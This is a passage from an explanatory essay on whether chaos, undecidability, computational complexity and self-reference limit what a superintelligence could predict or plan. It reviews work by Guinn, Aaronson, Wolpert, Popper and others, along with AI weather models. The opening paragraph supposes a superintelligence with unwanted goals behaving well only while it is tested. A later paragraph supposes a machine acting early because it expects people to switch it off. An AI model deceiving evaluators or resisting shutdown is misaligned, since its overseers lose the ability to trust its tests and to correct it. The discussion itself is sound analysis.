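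Successful predictions about current models are harder to repeat for a superintelligence. Developers predicted GPT-4's scores from a series of smaller models of the same type, and they could check the prediction and correct their methods afterwards. With the first superintelligence, they would have to extrapolate beyond every system they had tested. Tests also predict a model's behaviour after release only if it behaves the same way in both situations. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If instrumental convergence holds, a superintelligence with unwanted goals would have a good reason to pass its tests, so its good behaviour in them would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

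## How far ahead can anyone predict a chaotic world?

A superintelligence with a long plan would need to make forecasts. Even if people could not guess its next move, it might be unable to predict whether it will rain in a month. Some critics of the singularity think this matters a great deal. They argue that much of the world is chaotic, and that chaos limits foresight in ways no amount of intelligence can overcome. The mathematics is sound and fairly simple, but its implications for the power of a superintelligence are less clear.

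### The forecast horizon

Errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially until they are about as large as the system allows. Write δ for the error in the first measurement. After a time *t* the error has grown to roughly

δ*e*^(λ*t*).

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which errors grow. If λ is 0.69 per day, for example, errors double every day. Now write Δ for the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, so the forecast horizon is

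*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The range of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so long forecasts require very precise measurements. If errors double every day, halving the measurement error gains one day. Gaining ten days requires a measurement about 1,000 times more precise, and gaining twenty days requires one about a million times more precise.

The formula already assumes a perfect theory and a perfect computer, so a more intelligent forecaster can extend the horizon only by measuring more accurately or by choosing to predict something else. But some horizons are already very long. The solar system is chaotic, yet errors in predicting its motion take millions of years to grow appreciably, and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Calling a system chaotic is therefore not very informative unless we also know how fast errors grow and how much error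 matters.

### Pinball

The path of a pinball can be predicted only a short way ahead. Suppose a simplified table has three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the next. A ball that arrives slightly off course hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle, leaves in a different direction, and moves further off course on the way to the next bumper. With these dimensions, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5/2, or 5. If the factor is exactly 5, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

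| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre (a hair) | 2.9 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre (a small bacterium) | 5.7 |
| One ten-billionth of a metre (an atom) | 11.4 |
| A million times smaller than an atom | 20.0 |

Even a player who knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom could follow it for only about 11 bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would add fewer than 9 bounces, and such a measurement may not be meaningful, since the ball and bumpers are made of jostling atoms.

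Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Experts avoid the bumpers where they can. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it there, and aim it up a ramp that scores points and rolls it back to the flippers. Each catch removes the error that has built up, so they seldom need to foresee more than one shot, and the 11-bounce limit on prediction doesn't limit their score.

### Guinn's argument

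*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (Guinn, 2020) uses the forecast horizon to argue that superintelligence would be a disappointment. Guinn says the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it, so one agent is more intelligent than another if it does this better. He then tests how much an agent would improve at this if it had much more accurate knowledge.

His first test uses a very simple rule. An object's position *x*, in metres, changes once a second, and each new position is the square of the last one minus 1.9:

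*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁² − 1.9.

The object starts at 0.5, moves to −1.65, then to about 0.82, and keeps jumping without ever repeating its pattern. Guinn counted the steps until a forecast was wrong by more than 50 per cent. This took 49 steps with a starting error of one ten-billionth of a metre, and 74 with an error a million times smaller.

Those two results imply that errors grow about 1.7-fold per step. In his most extreme case, Guinn cut the starting error to around the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which he takes to be the smallest distance anyone could ever measure. At that growth rate, the formula predicts a horizon of about 153 steps. Guinn found a horizon of about 154, or 3.14 times the original 49.

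He got a similar result for an example of the three-body problem, in which three objects attract one another by gravity. Improving the accuracy from 10⁻¹⁰ metres to 10⁻³⁵ metres extended the horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394 seconds. On average, each tenfold improvement added less than six minutes.

Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines "may only be marginally better than human ability" at predicting and planning. His experiments don't support this. With an improvement of 25 orders of magnitude, the three-body forecast reached 5.6 times as far, which is more than a marginal gain. The gain is small relative to the improvement, but someone competing with the machine would care about how far ahead it could predict rather than how efficiently it did so.

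He also starts from a very generous estimate of human ability. People can measure to one ten-billionth of a metre in a few laboratories, but they make most of their plans with far cruder information. If someone judged the object's starting position by eye as 0.51 metres instead of 0.50, their forecast would put the object on the wrong side of zero by the seventh step. A machine with laboratory accuracy could predict about seven times as far ahead as that person.

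Guinn points out that a small advantage can be worth a lot. A machine that could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading, and an accountant who finds 3 per cent more in tax savings will get the work. He treats this as a reason to worry about jobs, but it also weakens his claim that such machines are unlikely to outsmart people, because an equally small advantage could decide a conflict.

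The definition of intelligence is a further problem, because much of what intelligent people do isn't forecasting the exact state of a chaotic system. Someone who designs a bridge chooses materials and shapes that behave predictably, and someone who proves a theorem need not forecast anything in the outside world. Guinn's argument from chaos therefore shows only that one kind of task gets harder very quickly. He has a second argument, based on the number of possible futures a planner must search, that doesn't depend on chaos.

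### What stays predictable

Heninger and Johnson drew a narrower conclusion in their introduction to AI Impacts' investigation of chaos. They considered a superintelligence much stronger than Bostrom's, with unlimited memory and computing power and bound only by the laws of physics. If such a system can't do something, no weaker system can either.

Heninger and Johnson describe two reasons why a machine might not be able to do a task much better than people. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them perfectly. Others are so hard that even a machine with unlimited intelligence would do them badly, and these include most attempts to predict chaotic systems in detail. A superintelligence could reduce the errors in its measurements, theories and arithmetic, but thermal and quantum noise would remain, and chaos would amplify it. They accept that there are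 undoubtedly many other tasks at which a machine could greatly outperform people.

Some things about a chaotic system can still be predicted. Guinn's object always stays between −2 and 2, which anyone could discover from rough measurements. A forecaster could also learn how often it is above zero by watching it for a long time, without being able to predict where it will be at step 1,000. Heninger and Johnson say that when the statistics of a chaotic system are predictable, people can also produce imitations that behave much like the original.

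Statistical forecasts can fail too. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts, so a forecaster may not know which set of statistics to use. Some regularities may remain even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but deny that it could recover the detail that chaos has destroyed.

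The accumulating errors that Neil Lawrence describes in his criticism of Bostrom come mainly from simplified theories rather than from measurement, because nobody can simulate the whole world. Lawrence thinks reducing these errors takes exponentially more computation, so beyond some point a faster computer hardly helps. He compares intelligence to precision in engineering. Machine tools cut metal far more accurately than any craftsman, and people used them to make better tools, but no tool will ever be infinitely precise.

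This is a good reason to expect that self-improvement will level off somewhere, but it doesn't show that the limit is near human ability. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that it is far above us. He doubts only that the results would be as unimaginable as people claim, since computers already forecast the weather far better than we can and nobody finds that unimaginable.

Lawrence also complains that Bostrom's machines act with too much confidence. Bostrom describes a machine that can never be quite sure it has achieved its goal, so it keeps consuming resources to become more certain. Lawrence thinks an intelligent system would instead hold back when the outcome is uncertain, because its effort might be wasted. Holding back is sensible when acting would use a lot of resources and waiting would lose little. But a machine with plenty of spare resources might find it worthwhile to remove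 even a slight doubt, and if it expected people to switch it off, waiting would be riskier.

### Weather and the two-week limit

Meteorologists have probably studied how far ahead forecasts can work more closely than anyone. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual estimate to 1966, when Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, forecasts would become useless after about two weeks.

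In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit might be absolute. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system hundreds of kilometres across, and then spread to the larger scales. Better measurements leave smaller errors, but these grow faster, so the growth rate λ is not constant and the formula for the horizon is too optimistic.

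Suppose, to take invented figures, that an error needs two days to spread from weather patterns 500 kilometres across to patterns twice that size, and 60 per cent as long for each halving of the scale below that. An error that starts at an extremely small scale then takes

2 + 1.2 + 0.72 + … = 5 days

to get there. Measuring even smaller features would add almost nothing. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stricter limit, which ordinary chaos doesn't have. In Guinn's map, by contrast, a forecaster who kept improving the measurement could keep extending the horizon.

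*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known modern estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast. The team used very detailed European and American models of the global atmosphere. In some experiments they ran the same model twice from nearly identical starting states and watched the two runs drift apart. One run stood in for the real weather, so the model matched that weather's behavior exactly and only the difference in starting states could spoil the forecast. According to Penn State, where Zhang worked, forecasts for the middle latitudes were already reliable nine to ten days ahead, and new technology could add another four or five days.

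Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) argues that even a nearly perfect model and starting errors a tenth of their present size would extend forecasts by five days at most. This is a real-world example of the poor returns that Guinn found in his equations.

Two weeks is a rough figure, though. Vonich and Hakim mention similar experiments in which errors levelled off only after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random error, and such averages have kept a little skill for about 23 days.

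### What AI weather models show

The newest weather models use neural networks instead of solving the equations of physics. The networks learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours, then apply this step repeatedly to forecast further ahead. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that such models have outperformed the best conventional ones at forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

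Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that AI weather models have also begun to rival physics-based ones in probabilistic forecasts about a month ahead. Such a forecast might say that a region will probably be wetter than usual, which is much easier than predicting whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon. The AI models depend on conventional ones for their training records and usually for their starting conditions, and they can do worse on record-breaking extremes.

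Vonich and Hakim looked for starting conditions that would have made forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, as accurate as possible. They ran each forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments needed were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere. Across 732 forecasts, the error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set that they adjusted over 32 days, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

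Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather being predicted. They claim only that such starting conditions exist, and they argue that this would be surprising if small errors really did ruin every forecast within two weeks. However, the adjustments may partly have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the reduction in error peaked at 21 per cent after four days, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast at the same point.

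AI models may also be unable to measure how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found that these models are chaotic but lack the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Their tiniest errors lack the explosive early growth seen in detailed physical models. Chen and colleagues found much the same in four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, although they tested only one starting date. A model in which small errors grow too slowly could easily make the atmosphere seem predictable further ahead than it is.

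Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast features of the weather. Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps. Forecasts from the version with a one-day step stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The hourly version captures finer changes and has something closer to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

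A simpler test supports their explanation better. They trained 12 networks of the same design on an artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Some networks received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, and others received more. The network with the coarsest data predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately than the network that received everything. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them, so their rapidly growing errors didn't affect its predictions.

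This result challenges the idea of a superintelligence as a lesser version of the Laplacean predictor, following as many particles as it can, because a forecaster may do better by ignoring most of the detail. It also challenges confident pessimism about prediction. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and 40 years of data was enough.

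So far, though, AI forecasts take much less computing and are somewhat better than earlier ones, but they don't predict daily weather much further ahead. The two-week estimate may prove too low for large weather patterns, but nobody has yet shown how to find Vonich and Hakim's starting conditions in time to use them in a forecast.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Popular arguments from chaos often go further than the evidence supports. An article in The Conversation presents the view that an unstoppable, endlessly growing intelligence would "by definition" have to predict the future accurately, which randomness in physics may prevent. It then considers the reply that the universe might be deterministic in a way that only a superintelligence could discover. The first point does little to rule out a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which need not foresee everything. The reply doesn't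 help much either, because even with knowledge of hidden deterministic laws, predicting a chaotic system would require extremely accurate measurements.

Defenders of the forecast reply more generally that people already plan successfully in the same chaotic world. People wiped out smallpox and landed on the Moon by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to predict. An argument that superintelligence is impossible because planning requires prediction and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable would also rule out capable humans.

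To rule out a powerful superintelligence, a critic would therefore also have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Nobody has shown this, and doing so would be very hard. It would imply that human science is almost finished too, which few people believe. The critic would also have to rule out every way of avoiding or steering a chaotic system.

This reply works well against Guinn, who concludes that machines will be only slightly better than people at planning. It works less well against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some tasks have a low ceiling. It also doesn't show that a superintelligence would be powerful. If nobody knows how much regularity is left to find, defenders don't know either. They can fairly say there is no particular reason to expect hardly any, but that is a weaker claim than a forecast of world domination.

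Chaos makes some plans unreliable. A plan that works only if a hurricane reaches a certain port on a certain day three months from now is a bad plan, however intelligent the planner. A superintelligence would presumably know this and either choose a plan that didn't depend on the weather or wait until a week beforehand to decide.

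## Which predictions are beyond any computer?

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure the world precisely enough. Other limits would remain even with perfect measurements. For some kinds of question, no single method can answer every case, and for others, the known methods could take longer than the universe has existed. Some processes may have no shortcut, so a forecaster would have to work through every step. A forecast can also fail because it changes the thing it describes. Critics of the singularity sometimes mention these limits together, but mathematicians have proved some and only conjectured others, and some would hinder a superintelligence much more than others.

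### Undecidable problems

The halting problem is to tell, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. A proof that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no program can do this correctly in every case.

1. Suppose that someone has written a program *H* that always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. It is then easy to write a second program, *D*. Given the text of any program, *D* uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If the answer is "stops", *D* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", *D* stops.
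3. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* answers "stops", *D* runs forever. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* stops.
4. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

A program like *H* would have been very useful. It could have settled Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check the even numbers one by one and stop at the first exception. *H* would only have to predict whether that program stops.

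In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. If a property concerns what a program computes, rather than how its text is written, and only some programs have it, then no program can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property. So a superintelligence could not have a method for predicting what every possible program will do, and people can't have a method that checks every possible AI for dangerous behaviour.

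Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't put the answer for a particular program out of reach. A program that counts down from ten stops, and engineers routinely prove that much more complicated ones do too. A checking program can also be allowed to answer "don't know", in which case an engineer can rewrite the program being checked until the check succeeds. This is practical when designing a system from scratch, but less useful with today's AI models, because their behaviour comes from training and wasn't written with a proof in mind.

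The halting proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ states. If it gets no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so running it for 2ⁿ steps will always show whether it halts. But for real machines this can take too long, since even 300 bits would require about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

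### Problems that take too long

Scott Aaronson's *P ?= NP* (2017) connects the limits on what can be computed at all with the limits on what can be computed in a reasonable time. No mechanical procedure can tell whether an arbitrary mathematical statement is true. A computer can tell whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by trying every string up to that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with *n*.

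Computer scientists usually call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. A large jigsaw puzzle, for example, may take a long time to solve, but anyone can see at a glance whether the pieces fit. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP.

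Suppose a planner faces a series of yes-or-no choices and has to try every combination. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, and each further choice doubles the number. Because the work grows this fast, a computer that could just manage 50 choices would manage only about 70 if it became a million times faster.

| Steps needed for a problem of size *n* | What a millionfold faster computer adds |
|---|---|
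| *n* | Problems a million times larger |
| *n*² | Problems 1,000 times larger |
| *n*³ | Problems 100 times larger |
| 1.1ⁿ | About 145 more items |
| 2ⁿ | About 20 more items |

Planning gets harder still when the planner can't see everything. In the usual model, each action changes the state of the world with known probabilities, and the planner receives only clues about the current state. A full plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of clues. With two possible clues at each step, there are over a billion possible series after 30 steps.

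Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning of this kind over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for all the others, including everything in NP. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no program can always tell whether some plan reaches a given expected score.

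The second result is a theorem that rests on no unproved assumption. The first shows that such planning takes too long, but only on the assumption that PSPACE contains problems outside P. Nearly all computer scientists believe it does, and most believe the stronger claim that P and NP differ, but nobody had proved either when Aaronson wrote his survey.

These results mean that even a superintelligence couldn't plan perfectly in every situation. But if rewards count for less the later they come, a planner can ignore the distant future and lose very little. People don't plan perfectly either, and Aaronson points out that hardness of this kind would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, he writes, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not fast solutions to every NP problem. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*,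 he similarly describes human mathematics as a hit-or-miss business that depends on shortcuts built up over a very long time.

### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find their outcome than to run them step by step. Most of his examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change at the same time by a simple rule.

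Gershenson (2011), in *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy*, explains the idea with the Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. In one run from a random start, part of the grid was still changing after 861 steps, but by step 1,416 only fixed and repeating shapes were left. Gershenson thinks that even someone who knows the rules and the starting pattern can't know the result without running the game.

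Many patterns in Conway's Game of Life can be predicted without running every step. A glider, a group of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so on an empty grid it will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally after 4,000 steps. Someone who has watched a few random starts can also predict roughly how the next one will end, with small shapes scattered across a grid where about 3 per cent of the cells are alive.

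Mathematicians have proved a narrower form of irreducibility. The Game of Life can imitate any computer, given a suitable starting pattern. A general method for computing the game's distant future much faster than running it step by step would therefore speed up every computation, and some computations provably can't be sped up that much. So no such method works for every starting pattern, though the distant future may be easy to compute for many of them.

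Most of Wolfram's examples have not been proved irreducible, and irreducibility is hard to judge by eye. In the automaton called Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the previous row was black. A single black cell grows into an intricate triangle, yet a formula gives any row directly. Row 1,024 has only two black cells, each 1,024 places from the centre. Rule 30 is almost as simple, but its central column looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th cell of that column takes at least about *n* steps, so the irreducibility of one of his best-known examples was still a conjecture. Gershenson, citing Wolfram, writes that the whole universe is irreducible, which is a far larger conjecture.

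Even if a process is truly irreducible, a computer that runs faster than the process could still predict it by computing every step. Where that would take too long, as with every molecule in the atmosphere, forecasters have to use simplified models. Gershenson notes that the less a model leaves out, the longer it takes to run, but irreducibility doesn't show how good the best simplified model could be.

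Kurzweil has written about Wolfram several times, but he doesn't treat Wolfram's ideas as a problem for his own forecasts. He accepts that some automata can't be predicted without running them, and in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he uses this to defend free will, since a person's decisions might be fully determined and still impossible to know in advance. He disagrees with Wolfram that simple rules are enough to explain complicated things like people. He argues that an automaton's patterns stay at much the same level of complexity however long it runs, and that more complexity requires evolution.

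Irreducibility doesn't undermine Kurzweil's forecasts, because they concern totals rather than individual projects. His defence of free will is harder to reconcile with his expectation that a computer could run a copy of someone's brain faster than the original. Such a computer could go through all the steps of a decision before the person did.

### Forecasts that the subject can read

Suppose a lamp has a sensor that reads a computer's forecast of whether the lamp will be on at noon, and a switch that turns it off if the forecast is "on" and on if the forecast is "off". The forecast will be wrong however powerful the computer is. The lamp involves no chaos and very little computation, and even a child who saw the forecast could say what would happen. A predictor is bound to be wrong only if it has to give its forecast to the lamp.

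The philosopher Jenann Ismael used devices like this in 2019 to argue against the Laplacean predictor. They seem to create a paradox. In a deterministic world, an intellect with complete knowledge should be able to work out what the lamp will do, yet the lamp can do the opposite of whatever the intellect announces. Ismael's answer is that the state of the *whole* world, including the intellect and its announcement, fixes what the lamp does, and determinism doesn't guarantee that some announcement will come true. So the world can be deterministic even though no intellect inside it could reveal a correct forecast of everything.

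David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned a similar thought into a theorem. Write *u* for the entire history of the universe. A device has a set-up *X*(*u*), which includes the question it is dealing with, and an answer *Y*(*u*), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose that some quantity has the value Γ(*u*). The device can infer Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a set-up that guarantees

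*Y*(*u*) = 1 exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ.

Wolpert shows that this describes observing, remembering and controlling as well as predicting. Let Γ be the opposite of the device's answer, Γ(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*). To tell whether Γ is 1, the device would have to answer 1 exactly when it answers −1. No set-up can do that, so every device has at least one quantity it can't infer.

A second theorem shows that if the set-ups of two devices can vary independently, at most one device can infer the other's answers. If the first is set to give the same yes-or-no answer as the second, and the second is set to give the opposite answer to the first, they can't both succeed. Two rival superintelligences therefore could not both predict each other completely.

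These proofs need no assumptions about physics. They depend only on the predictor being part of the world it predicts, so no amount of intelligence would overcome the limits they establish. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, stresses that they hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer.

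But the theorems rule out very few predictions. The one quantity in the first proof is artificial, and a device that could not infer it could still predict every election, hurricane and share price. Wolpert himself says only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". A superintelligence could also avoid the problem with the lamp by keeping its forecast secret. It could not always do this with people, since it might have to tell them something to influence them, but people rarely do the exact opposite of what someone predicts.

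### The argument from complexity

Several critics have used the theory of hard problems to argue against an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his six arguments is that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and that no amount of computing power can make an undecidable problem decidable.

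Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a machine need not solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since plenty of solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. This seems right, and it answers half of Walsh's argument. He also replied that quantum computers, or some undiscovered kind of machine, might avoid the limits. This reply is much weaker, because quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems either, and Aaronson reports a widely studied conjecture that some NP problems are hard even for them.

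Walsh anticipates a better objection, that the hardness of a problem usually concerns its worst case and AI often succeeds with rules of thumb. He answers that there must be limits to how good such rules can be. He is right, but he gives no reason to think those limits are close to human ability.

#### Naam's calculation

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam suggests, by analogy with the fastest approximate methods in chemistry, that the work of designing a mind might grow with the square of its intelligence. An AI that could do twice as much work would then design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent.

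In his first version, Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from dividing 1.41 by the AI's own 2. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that this makes no sense, because the AI could simply copy itself and get a successor that is 100 per cent as intelligent. Naam's updated version is more careful. The successor is now about 40 per cent more intelligent than the AI, the next one 19 per cent more intelligent than that, and the gains keep shrinking until the AI's intelligence has doubled:

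2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the work grows as the square of intelligence. If it grows as intelligence to the power *p*, the same reasoning gives a total increase of 2^(1/(*p* − 1)). The increase is twofold with *p* = 2, fourfold with *p* = 1.5, and about a thousandfold with *p* = 1.1. Naam acknowledges that growth very close to linear would be an exception, but nobody knows what *p* is. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, William Hertling (2014) compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, where the answer depends on several factors that nobody can determine.

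Gwern mainly objects that Naam's calculation holds resources fixed. If each increase in intelligence takes more computing than the last, an AI could get more computers. Naam's calculation, like Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, is therefore strongest against a very sudden takeoff, in which a machine becomes godlike "in a blink of an AI".

#### From hard problems to weak machines

Gwern also reconstructs the general argument that complexity will keep AI weak. In this argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small examples of them. The best machine would therefore solve only slightly larger examples than people do, gain slightly more from doing so, and have little effect in the long run. Gwern doubts nearly every step. Walsh would not accept all of them either, since he expects AI to have a large impact on work and war.

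The first step is mistaken because the hardest examples of a problem can be much harder than the ones people meet. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Naam's own example of an intractable problem was protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately by learning from known shapes, without solving the exact equations.

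Aaronson warns against taking this too far. For many NP problems, even getting reasonably close to the best answer is provably as hard as finding it. He also suspects that experience misleads us, since people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. The cryptography that protects credit-card numbers on the internet works only because some problems are hard in practice and not just in the worst case, so a superintelligence probably couldn't break a good cipher just by thinking about it.

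A superintelligence might not have to solve a hard problem, since the problem protects something only if there is no way around it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got at protected data without solving the underlying mathematical problems. It tampered with computers in the post, tapped cables between data centres, and obtained keys through the courts or by theft.

Better hardware or more careful programming can also make one machine thousands of times faster than another, even when difficulty grows at the same rate for both. Gwern suggests that this could let the faster machine handle problems twice or ten times as large. That is true if the work grows as the cube of the problem's size (*n*³). If the work doubles with each extra choice, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, and it needs a better method to go much further.

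Gwern's other example is the brain. A person has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, which has 760 million. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, and people are not 113 times better than cats at most things that cats do. But people went to the Moon, so returns that are poor on whatever scale one uses can still have enormous consequences.

#### The chess experiment

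Guinn tested for such returns in the second half of *Limits of the Technological Singularity*. He had the chess program Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves. Stockfish then looked for the best next move in each resulting position, with a limit on how many future positions it could examine. Guinn judged its choices against the best three moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions, about 17 billion, which took roughly four hours.

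Deeper searches matched the standard more often, but the improvement soon slowed. A search of 2³⁰ positions was no more likely to find the best move than a search of 2²³, though it examined 128 times as many. Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions, each doubling changed the program's choice in only 5 per cent of cases. Guinn concluded that exponentially more computing brings only modest gains.

The best answer is in his own paper, where he says that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games. On the chess rating scale, that is a lead of roughly 70 to 150 points. If every doubling of speed were worth 100 points, a computer a thousand times faster would lead by about 1,000 points and score 99.7 per cent against the slower one. Real gains are probably smaller, because a changed move isn't always a better one and strong players often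 draw, but small differences per move clearly add up over a game.

An advantage in single games grows over a series. Using ratings from 2016, Gwern calculates that the best chess program would have scored about 94 per cent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and won about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

Searching more positions is also just one way to play better. As Guinn mentions, DeepMind's AlphaZero easily beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second, but its neural network was much better at selecting which ones to examine. Guinn replies that neural networks also stop improving at some point, however much data or computing they get. That is true of individual networks, but researchers have kept building better ones. His experiment also varied only the amount of search, not how well the program evaluated positions.

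## How far can people and societies be predicted?

Several philosophers have argued that because people change their minds and read forecasts about themselves, societies would be unpredictable even to someone with perfect measurements and a very fast computer. Researchers have also measured how well anyone can predict individual lives, the spread of online posts and political events. Their results depend a great deal on what they tried to predict and how far ahead.

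### Popper on future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued against historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. The core of his argument has three steps.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
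3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is the important one. Anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already know what it was, so it would no longer be a future discovery. Popper also thought he could prove this step more formally. He argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, because it would finish the prediction only after it had the results. He extended this to groups of predictors who exchange what they learn, and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

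In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone applies this criticism to Kurzweil. He objects when people treat Kurzweil's predictions as science because they seem to follow from exponential laws of history, but he doesn't mind them as personal opinions.

Popper's argument doesn't obviously affect forecasts of rates, though. A forecaster might predict that the price of computing will halve without knowing how engineers will do it. Popper said that his argument still allows many social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. The argument in his preface therefore doesn't refute Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing.

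It is weaker against a later part of the book, where Popper distinguishes laws from trends. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and he warned that a trend that had lasted for centuries, such as population growth, could change within a decade. The world's population growth rate peaked six years after the book came out.

Some of Kurzweil's other forecasts depend on particular discoveries. Predicting when medicine will add a year to life expectancy every year requires assuming that certain treatments exist to be found. Nobody can check this assumption beforehand, for the reason Popper gave, though it may be true.

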